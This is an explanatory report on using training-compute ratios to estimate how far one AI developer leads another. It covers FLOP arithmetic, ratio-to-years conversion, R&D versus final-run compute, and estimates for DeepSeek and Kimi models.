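# Training compute gaps as a measure of lead between AI developers

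## What a compute lead is and how a ratio becomes a length of time

A compute lead measures how far one artificial intelligence (AI) developer is ahead of another by comparing the amount of computing each puts into its models. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek train their models by having computers adjust billions of numbers inside them, called parameters or weights, until the models do well on a very large body of data. Nearly all of this work is arithmetic, so an analyst can count it. If one developer did ten times as much arithmetic as another, the ratio between them is ten. A ratio is hard to interpret by itself, but it can be converted into a length of time because the leading developers multiply their training compute by roughly four or five every year. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so a developer with ten times the compute of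 another is about a year and a half ahead by this measure.

### Counting the arithmetic

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers (the letters stand for "floating-point operation"). Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. A chip's speed is a different quantity, FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse on the page. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, connect them with an example. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, so one A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the total for a training run. (A real run gets less out of each chip than the peak speed promises; the share it does get is its utilization.)

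Modern training runs take far more than a chip-week of compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI training, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵. A single A100 running at peak speed would have needed thirty years to train GPT-3 and about two thousand to train GPT-4. For xAI's later Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

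Numbers like these describe the final training run, which directly produces a released model. It includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or work through problems, but not the experiments that came before. Developers also need chips for those experiments, for models they never release, and for answering their users. A developer's compute fleet is all the AI chips it can use at a given date, owned or rented.

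Fleets contain chips of different makes and ages, so analysts measure them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second and Amazon's Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion, so a Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100. OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

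The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, with both measured the same way. The ratio is meaningful if it compares two developers' fleets or their final training runs, but not if it compares one developer's fleet with the other's final run.

### Why analysts look at compute at all

More training compute has tended to produce better models. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of its error in predicting data. Lower loss usually brings better performance on actual tasks, although Heim and Koessler point out that this link is less smooth. On some tasks, performance fell as models grew and then rose, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

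In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated how much of the progress comes from compute. They related the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to each model's training compute, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times as much compute was associated with a rise of 0.79 in the log-odds of the score, enough to take a model from 50 percent to about 69 percent. For frontier models, the most capable of their time, they attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute.

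The frontier result rests on the scores of only two models, the best at the start of the period and the best at the end, and on a mathematics benchmark compute's share was closer to three-quarters. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 percent of the variation. Even after accounting for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much out of their compute as models near the bottom. Compute is therefore a decent guide to where the frontier stands but a poor one to which of two particular models is better.

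One reason to compare training compute instead of testing the models is that compute can be estimated before training begins. A developer settles the size of a large run before starting it, and Heim and Koessler note that the planned design and quantity of data are enough for an estimate. A company that rents out the chips can also confirm the total without seeing the model or its data. Benchmarks offer neither advantage, and they go out of date. The European Union's AI Act relies on these properties of compute when it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever the model can do.

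Compute also gives some information about a developer's next model, while a test score describes only the model tested. Most of the chips that trained this year's model will still be available next year, and the data centers now under construction limit what the developer can attempt after that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the building time of a gigawatt-scale site at about two years.

A compute shortage can stay hidden for a while, because a developer with little compute may still produce one excellent model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but it cannot build many, or build them cheaply. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that a shortage makes it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users. In 2025 Anthropic spent over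 ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

### From a ratio to years

Suppose that the leader uses an amount of compute *L* today and the follower uses *F*, so that the compute ratio is *R* = *L*/*F*. Suppose also that the leader's compute multiplies by *g* every year. This number *g* is the growth factor. Going back *t* years, the leader was using *L* divided by *g* to the power *t*. The lead is the value of *t* at which that earlier amount equals what the follower uses now:

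$$\frac{L}{g^{t}} = F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g^{t} = R, \qquad \text{and} \qquad t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}.$$

In words, the lead in years is the logarithm of the compute ratio divided by the logarithm of the growth factor. (Any kind of logarithm will do, provided that both are of the same kind.)

A tenfold compute gap is a lead of 1.4 years if training compute grows fivefold a year, and 1.7 years if it grows fourfold. Each lead is the natural logarithm of 10 (2.303) divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, which is 1.609 for fivefold growth and 1.386 for fourfold. These two growth factors are the ends of the range that Epoch AI recommends for frontier models. Doubling times give the same answer without logarithms. At fivefold yearly growth, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take 17 months, or 1.4 years.

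| Compute ratio | Lead at fivefold growth | Lead at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 14 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 20 months |
| 50 | 29 months | 34 months |
| 100 | 34 months | 40 months |

The lead grows much more slowly than the ratio. Each doubling of the ratio adds five or six months, whether it goes from 2 to 4 or from 50 to 100. An analyst who is wrong by a factor of two about either developer's compute will therefore be wrong by five or six months about the lead. That error is tolerable when the true ratio is 50, but when the ratio is 1.5, it can hide the lead or make the other developer appear to be ahead.

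The formula assumes steady growth, but real fleets grow in steps as new data centers open. The growth factor must also be for the same quantity as the ratio, because fleets and training runs can grow at different rates.

A lead in compute may be quite different from a lead in ability. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gives a figure of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it describes as speculative, for OpenAI's earlier o1. That tenfold ratio converts to a compute lead of 17 to 20 months. Yet Epoch AI also observes that several developers released their own reasoning models within months of o1, and that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on at least some benchmarks. Better algorithms can make up for missing compute, so some analysts instead compare effective compute, which adjusts for algorithmic improvements.

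### Looking back and catching up

"Seventeen months behind" sounds like a statement about how long the follower will take to catch up. The formula above does not supply that, because it runs the leader's growth backwards. What it gives is the look-back lag: the time since the leading developers first used as much compute as the follower uses now. The catch-up time is the time the follower needs, at its own growth factor, to reach the leader's present compute. To get it, put the follower's growth factor into the formula in place of the leader's:

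$$\text{look-back lag} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g_{\text{leader}}}, \qquad \text{catch-up time} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g_{\text{follower}}}.$$

Suppose the leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and the follower with 10²⁵, and the leader's compute grows fivefold a year while the follower's grows threefold. The look-back lag, the time since the leader was at 10²⁵ FLOP, is 1.4 years. The catch-up time, how long the follower will take to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, is 2.1 years. The two are equal only when both developers' compute grows at the same rate. By the time the follower reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, the leader will be at nearly 3 × 10²⁷, and the ratio between them will have widened from 10 to 29.

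Data that Epoch AI collected up to January 2025 showed a similar pattern. Compute for the largest language models from China had been growing 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, against 4.8-fold for the largest from elsewhere. At their own growth rate, the Chinese models needed about two years to reach the level the others had already reached. Two years of 2.9-fold growth imply a compute ratio of about 8, which at the leaders' growth rate is a look-back lag of only about 1.4 years. The catch-up time was also less certain than the lag, since a different way of fitting the Chinese trend put growth at 3.5-fold a year and cut the two years to one and a half.

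Sometimes the follower grows faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In 2025 OpenAI had reportedly spent $16.3 billion and Anthropic $6.8 billion, a ratio of 2.4. At those rates, the look-back lag is nine or ten months and the catch-up time is under eight months. Because OpenAI's spending is also growing, Anthropic would need three years to draw level, if both rates last that long. The divisor in that calculation is the logarithm of 4/3, the ratio of the two growth factors.

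For capability as well as compute, how many months a follower is behind can be a poor forecast of how long it will take to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries, one of which stops developing AI. In its example, the follower starts six months behind but takes 12 months to reach the halted leader. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. These figures are the inputs and outputs of a scenario, not measurements.

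### Who makes these estimates, and in what order

Research institutes, chiefly Epoch AI, gather the underlying numbers. Export control analysts use compute ratios to judge what chip sales would change. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that without exports or smuggling the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much newly made AI computing power as China in 2026. It estimated that unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chip would shrink that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. These ratios compare countries, so putting them into the formula would not give any one developer's lead.

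Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told TIME that compute is "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress". The group's *Why America Wins* gives the United States about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 percent. At four- or fivefold annual growth, that ratio of five would convert to a lead of a year or more. The group's scenario has China only three to six months behind, because the American chips are split among many companies. The largest US project would hold 15 to 20 percent of the world total, while China could gather 10 percent into one national effort. That ratio of 1.5 to 2 converts to a lead of three to six months.

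The match is partly luck. Shares of the world's chips are a fleet measure, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the same scenario, projects that the global stock will grow only 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, a ratio of 2 is a lead of ten months.

So most of the effort goes into the inputs, and many of them are not public. "The best metrics are the numbers we don't have," Lennart Heim told TIME. An estimate takes them in roughly this order:

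1. Choose which compute to compare: final training runs, whole fleets, or R&D compute, which covers experiments and unreleased models as well as final runs.
2. Estimate individual training runs from published details, where a developer gives them.
3. For developers that publish little, infer the compute from chips, electrical power or spending.
4. Where estimates for one developer conflict, as they do for DeepSeek, find out whether they count the same thing.
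5. Choose a growth factor and convert the ratio into months.
6. Allow for differences in algorithms and data.
7. Compare the answer with what the developers' models can do.

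## Choosing which compute to compare: the final run, research spending or all chips

An analyst can compare two developers on the compute of their final training runs, on their R&D compute, or on their whole fleets of chips. A final run produces a model that people can test, so its compute helps explain how good that model is. R&D compute affects how fast a developer's future models will improve, and the size of the fleet also limits how many users the developer can serve. The estimated lead between the same two companies can differ by half a year depending on which measure the analyst uses.

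### What R&D compute and fleets are evidence of

Researchers have many ideas for improving models and need experiments to find out which ones work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats research labor and R&D compute as two inputs, each limiting how useful the other is. It borrows a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. With the same researchers, ten times the R&D compute would bring 2.8 times the progress. The exponents are a modeling choice, and the formula leaves out whatever a follower can copy from others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track.

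The total number of chips a developer has limits the size of its training runs, but developers stay well below that limit. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated for the Transformer article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, fifty times the size of GPT-4's, would probably have used around half of them for three months. In Josh You's words, that "would be pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed the chips for experiments and for its users.

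It can be hard to decide which chips to count toward a developer's total. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and counting those chips might raise OpenAI's total by around 25 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google owns more AI computing power than any other company, but Google DeepMind, its AI lab, probably uses less than half of it.

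Developers also differ widely in how they split compute between R&D and inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI collected spending on each from press reports and from the listing documents of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
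|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

If Z.ai spent as much in the second half of 2025 as in the first, Anthropic outspent it 150 to 1 on inference but only 11 to 1 on R&D, and 18 to 1 on the two combined. The combined ratio converts to a lead of 21 to 25 months, and the R&D ratio to a lead of 18 to 21 months. Comparing all compute overstates how far behind Z.ai's research was, because Z.ai spent so little on inference.

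Anthropic still spends most of its compute budget on R&D. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with less than a third spent on serving customers.

### How much R&D compute goes into released models

Companies rarely disclose how they divide R&D compute between final runs and everything else. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the division for MiniMax and Z.ai. Both companies joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and their listing documents reported their spending on R&D compute. Both had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final runs and compare it with that spending.

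They first matched each year of research spending with the models released in the year starting one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's research some months before it releases the model. For MiniMax, they matched spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models released in 2025. For Z.ai, they matched spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models released between October 2024 and September 2025.

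Epoch AI's database gives the compute of most of these models in FLOP, which Denain and Wu converted into dollars:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{training FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}.$$

The fraction is the number of chip-hours the run needed. The peak speed is normally that of Nvidia's H800 chip in 16-bit arithmetic, 989 trillion FLOP per second. For example, at 25 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million.

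Nobody outside the companies knows the true utilization or price, so Denain and Wu ran a Monte Carlo simulation, calculating the cost 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges to see how much the results varied. Prices ranged from $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and utilization from 15 to 35 percent for most training. They assumed lower utilization for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did, because generating the attempts takes much of the time. (Their main text gives 5 to 20 percent for this stage and their appendix 1 to 10 percent.) Each draw used the same utilization and price for all the models, because they thought both depend mostly on the market and the period. An error in either therefore shifts every model's cost in the same direction and does not average out.

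The figures for OpenAI come from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. Press reports gave $3 billion for training compute in 2024 and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years, which makes the research bill $2 billion and total R&D $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion. The reports drew on documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

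| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied spending on final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

At all three companies, more than three-quarters of R&D compute spending went to something other than the final runs of released models. That result is fairly reliable, given how different the companies are. The differences between their shares are much less certain, and a single model can change a company's share substantially.

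For OpenAI, that model is GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated the cost of its run directly from the hardware and time used, which it put at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip per hour, 65,000 chips running for 120 days would cost about $370 million, which is most of OpenAI's $480 million. For MiniMax, it is the video generator Hailuo 02, whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, close to Z.ai's. But that figure is too low, because the R&D total still includes research on Hailuo, and OpenAI's figures also include a video model, Sora Turbo.

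The R&D totals also have problems. Z.ai's total covers only fees paid to outside compute providers, so it leaves out any chips the company owns. MiniMax's total is $141 million for twelve months, but Epoch AI's separate breakdown puts the company's spending at $142 million for nine of those months. The two figures must cover different things, and if the twelve-month figure is too low, MiniMax's share is too high.

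Denain and Wu asked whether followers can skip some of the experiments that frontier companies must run to find out which ideas work. Followers can read publications, pick up rumors, or train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). If this lets them skip experiments, they should put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai does not clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies are too few to settle the question.

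### Two leads from the same spending

These figures allow two comparisons between OpenAI and each of the Chinese companies. The years in the table use the same fivefold and fourfold growth factors as before.

| OpenAI compared with | Quantity | Ratio | Lead at fivefold growth | Lead at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | R&D compute | 23 | 2.0 years | 2.3 years |
| Z.ai | Final runs | 18 | 1.8 years | 2.1 years |
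| MiniMax | R&D compute | 35 | 2.2 years | 2.6 years |
| MiniMax | Final runs | 15 | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Comparing R&D compute instead of final runs changes the lead over Z.ai by only about two months, but the lead over MiniMax by six or seven. MiniMax is further behind than Z.ai on R&D compute, while Z.ai is further behind on final runs. Leaving out Hailuo would put MiniMax further behind on both. The final-run figures are totals for all the models a company released in a year, so they do not compare each company's largest run.

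The spending periods also differ. Z.ai's year began six months after OpenAI's and MiniMax's began nine months after, and OpenAI was growing all that time. The look-back lag should start from the follower's own date, so those months should be added to the figures in the table. This makes Z.ai's lag in R&D compute about two and a half to two and three-quarter years, and MiniMax's three years or slightly more.

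All of these ratios are in dollars, but the growth factors are for FLOP, so the conversion works only if a dollar bought about the same amount of arithmetic at each company, which may not be true. If a developer pays twice as much for each chip-hour, its ratio doubles and its apparent lead grows by five or six months. Anthropic's accounts show that such price differences can be large. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The cost rose 77 percent in the third quarter, to nearly $10 billion. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that about half of that was short-term compute, at prices well above those of the company's long-term contracts. An analyst who attributed the whole rise to extra chips would therefore overestimate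 the growth in Anthropic's compute.

Utilization affects how each company's R&D compute divides between final runs and other work. Experiments leave chips idle while researchers fix bugs or wait between runs, and final runs use the chips more fully. If OpenAI's other R&D work got half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for 9.6 percent of the dollars but 17.5 percent of the FLOP.

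An analyst could avoid mixing units by using the growth rate of spending to convert the ratio into years. OpenAI's total compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, its R&D ratio of 23 with Z.ai is a lead of 2.9 years, which is how long ago OpenAI's budget was as small as Z.ai's is now. Because chips have become cheaper for the same speed, this figure overstates how long ago OpenAI could run only as much computation as Z.ai can now.

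### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

The best model does not always have the largest final run, which complicates comparisons of final runs. Each earlier whole-number generation of OpenAI's GPT had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the last. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but it was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

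Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to advances in post-training. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use post-training to make models reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI roughly estimates that developers could then cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs at least as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind, and costs about a ninth as much.

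OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or kept training the smaller model until it had used as much compute. Either would have required more time, experiments and high-quality training data than OpenAI had. Experiments on a large model are slower and more expensive because the model has to attempt each practice task many times. Anthropic's models were also beating OpenAI's at coding, and the public had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI was unsure how much this mattered.

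OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion in 2025, even though a comparison of final runs alone would have shown its compute falling. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once the experiments are included.

The same is true of other developers' models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year. xAI's Grok 4 was trained in an exceptionally large run, but Transformer reported that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

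Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be a temporary exception, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total, and further gains would then require larger runs again. It also raised a problem of definition that will still apply to later models. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a small one, and it is unclear whether the small model's training compute should include the large model's. If it doesn't, the small model's final run can appear to take very little compute even though it depended on a much larger earlier run.

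### Matching the quantity to the question

The choice depends on what the analyst wants to know. Comparing final runs helps explain why one released model is better than another, if the analyst allows for differences in method like those between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Comparing R&D compute is more useful for judging whose models will improve faster over the next year or two. Comparing all chips helps show who could serve more users, or who has enough chips for a much larger run if it chose to do one.

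Often the only figures available for two developers measure different quantities, so the analyst has to convert one before comparing them. Denain and Wu's shares suggest that final runs take between a tenth and a quarter of R&D spending, and using the highest share instead of the lowest changes the estimated lead by six or seven months. That is a large error, but skipping the conversion causes a much larger one. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, and dividing that by the $27 million cost of Z.ai's final runs gives a ratio of about 250 and a lead of three and a half to four years, twice what the final runs alone imply. OpenAI's total compute spending was 14 times the cost of its own final runs, so the mismatch accounts for 20 to 23 months of that lead.

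## Estimating one training run from published details

An analyst can estimate the compute of a training run from the model or from the chips. The model's size and the amount of text it processed determine how much arithmetic the training needed, while the number of chips, their speed and their running time determine how much they could have done. Epoch AI says in *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, that it prefers to estimate from the model when a developer has published enough detail, because a chip-based estimate usually involves an assumption about utilization, the share of the chips' capacity that the training used. DeepSeek published the inputs for both calculations for DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, so it is a good test case.

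### Six operations per parameter per token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate of the compute that pre-training takes is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

where *N* is the number of active parameters, the part of the model that each token uses, and *D* is the number of tokens processed.

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per active weight for each training token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the model multiplies each active weight by one number and adds the product to a running sum, for 2 FLOP per weight. The backward pass works out how to change the weights. It takes about 4 FLOP per weight because each layer needs two calculations, each the same size as its forward calculation. One finds how the prediction error depends on the layer's weights, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's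 inputs, a result the layer below needs for its own calculation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists these three matrix multiplications for each of V3's linear layers. Updating the weights adds almost nothing because it happens once per batch, and V3's batches held about 63 million tokens for most of the run.

For many recent models, *N* is much smaller than the advertised size. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model: most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and each token goes to only eight of them, plus one that every token uses. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but each token uses 37 billion. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

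$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

An analyst who mistakenly used the total parameter count would get 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, that error would make DeepSeek appear about two years closer to the frontier than it was.

The token count needs checking too, because developers may report either the size of the dataset or the number of tokens the model processed. V3's learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the weight adjustments are at each point in training, shows that the model processed 14.8 trillion tokens: 10 trillion at a constant rate, 4.3 trillion at a falling rate and a final 0.5 trillion.

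### Where the formula fails

**Long contexts.** The formula counts only arithmetic that involves weights. Models also use attention, which compares each token with earlier tokens in the same sequence, and the cost of those comparisons grows with the sequence's length. Epoch AI gives a formula for this cost that depends on the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the comparison) and the size of the numbers lists they handle. V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each. Each head compares lists of 192 numbers and combines lists of 128. On average a token has half the sequence before it, so for a sequence of length *L*, attention adds

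$$3 \times 61 \times 2 \times 128 \times (192 + 128) \times \frac{L}{2} \approx 7.5 \times 10^{6} \times L$$

For DeepSeek-V3, the weights account for 6 × 37 billion active parameters, or 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, across the forward and backward passes. At the 4,096-token length that DeepSeek used for pre-training, attention adds about 14 percent, which raises V3's total from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 128,000 tokens, attention takes over four times as much compute as the weights, so a formula that counts only the weights misses most of the total.

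V3's chip-hours show the same effect. After pre-training, DeepSeek extended the model's context in two stages of 1,000 steps each, at lengths of 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens. The batch sizes imply that these stages processed about 126 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the pre-training total. They took 119,000 chip-hours, more than five times as much chip time per token as pre-training. The extra attention arithmetic explains a factor of about 3.3. DeepSeek also ran attention in a slower, more precise number format than most of its other arithmetic, which could explain most of the rest.

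If a developer trains on the same data several times, each pass takes as much compute as the first. A dataset of 5 trillion tokens used three times therefore counts as 15 trillion. Leaving out the repeats would make the compute estimate a third of the correct figure and shift the estimated lead by eight to ten months.

Reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate the model's attempts at a task. Generating a token takes a forward pass, at 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes the usual 6, so a token that the model both generates and trains on takes 8. Discarded attempts add more. If the model writes ten answers of equal length and trains on only the best one, each token in the training set requires 26 FLOP per active parameter, more than four times what the formula gives. An analyst would need to know how much text the model generated, including discarded attempts.

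### Counting chip time

Denain and Wu's cost formula converted FLOP into chip-hours. The estimate from the chips runs it in reverse:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{hours} \times 3600 \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization}.$$

Utilization is always well below 100 percent, because chips spend time moving data and waiting for one another. For V3, sending tokens to experts on other servers would have taken about as long as the computation, so DeepSeek designed its software to do both at once.

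DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, so 14.8 trillion took 2.664 million, which matches the pre-training total in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. That is about 54 days on the whole cluster. At the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The operation count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore implies a utilization of 35 percent, or 39 percent when attention is included.

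The 35 percent utilization figure comes from setting the two methods' results equal, so their agreement does not independently confirm the estimate. The figure is still a useful check, because a utilization of 5 percent or 120 percent would have meant that one of DeepSeek's published figures was wrong or that the analyst had misread it. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30 percent for large language models. The evidence behind such ranges is thin. In a study of what drives the growth in training compute, Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models.

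Many developers now do much of their training in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the theoretical peak speed on these chips. Measured against that peak, the V3 run's utilization is half as high. The right-hand column below gives the estimates that an analyst without the token count would reach by assuming a typical utilization.

| Peak speed used for V3 | FLOP possible at that speed | Implied utilization | Estimate if utilization is 30–50% |
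|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 2.8–4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 8-bit | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 17% | 5.7–9.5 × 10²⁴ |

V3's training took the same number of operations in both rows. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for precision, so 8-bit and 16-bit operations each count as one FLOP. The utilization and the peak speed must refer to the same format. An analyst who combined the 8-bit peak with a typical utilization would overestimate V3's compute by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9 and put DeepSeek four to nine months closer to the leaders than it was. Neither peak describes the run exactly, since DeepSeek did most of the large matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic but kept attention and several other parts in more precise formats.

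Developers also use this calculation in planning. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the team behind that mixture-of-experts model expected to have 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, or 860,000 chip-hours. They calculated the FLOP this would provide and designed the model to fit.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3

DeepSeek's next main generation came in two sizes. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The smaller V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4-Pro, about three times V3's figure, and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4-Flash, less than V3's.

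Running the chip calculation backwards gives a sense of the scale. With V3's hardware and efficiency, V4-Pro's pre-training would have taken about 7.9 million H800 hours, or 160 days on V3's cluster. A developer would probably use more chips for such a run, or faster ones. (How many chips DeepSeek has is a separate and much more disputed question.)

Long contexts could matter more for V4 than they did for V3, because DeepSeek lengthened its training sequences in steps from 4,000 tokens to a million. With V3's kind of attention, a token in a million-token sequence would take about 35 times as much compute as the formula gives. V4's attention needs much less. In about half of V4-Pro's layers, every four tokens are compressed into one entry, and each token attends to only 1,024 of these entries and the tokens nearest to it. The other layers compress 128 tokens into one entry. The formula therefore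 still underestimates V4-Pro's compute, but by far less than a factor of 35. The amount depends on how many tokens DeepSeek trained on at each length.

Even the number of active parameters can be ambiguous. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists a later model's count as "8B/16B". An analyst has to find out which figure applied during pre-training, and for how much of it, because using the wrong one could throw the estimate off by a factor of two.

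Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is larger than V4-Pro. *Kimi K3*, a reference page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, takes its figures from Moonshot's model card and lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion. The page doesn't give a token count, so the formula can only give the training compute per trillion tokens, which is 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

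Other models' token counts suggest a plausible range for K3's pre-training compute. Moonshot trained K3's predecessor on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). If K3 was trained on the same number, its pre-training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly as much as V4-Pro's. If it was trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro, it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The higher figure seems more likely because developers tend to use more data for larger models, but that is a guess.

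| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | 6 × *N* × *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
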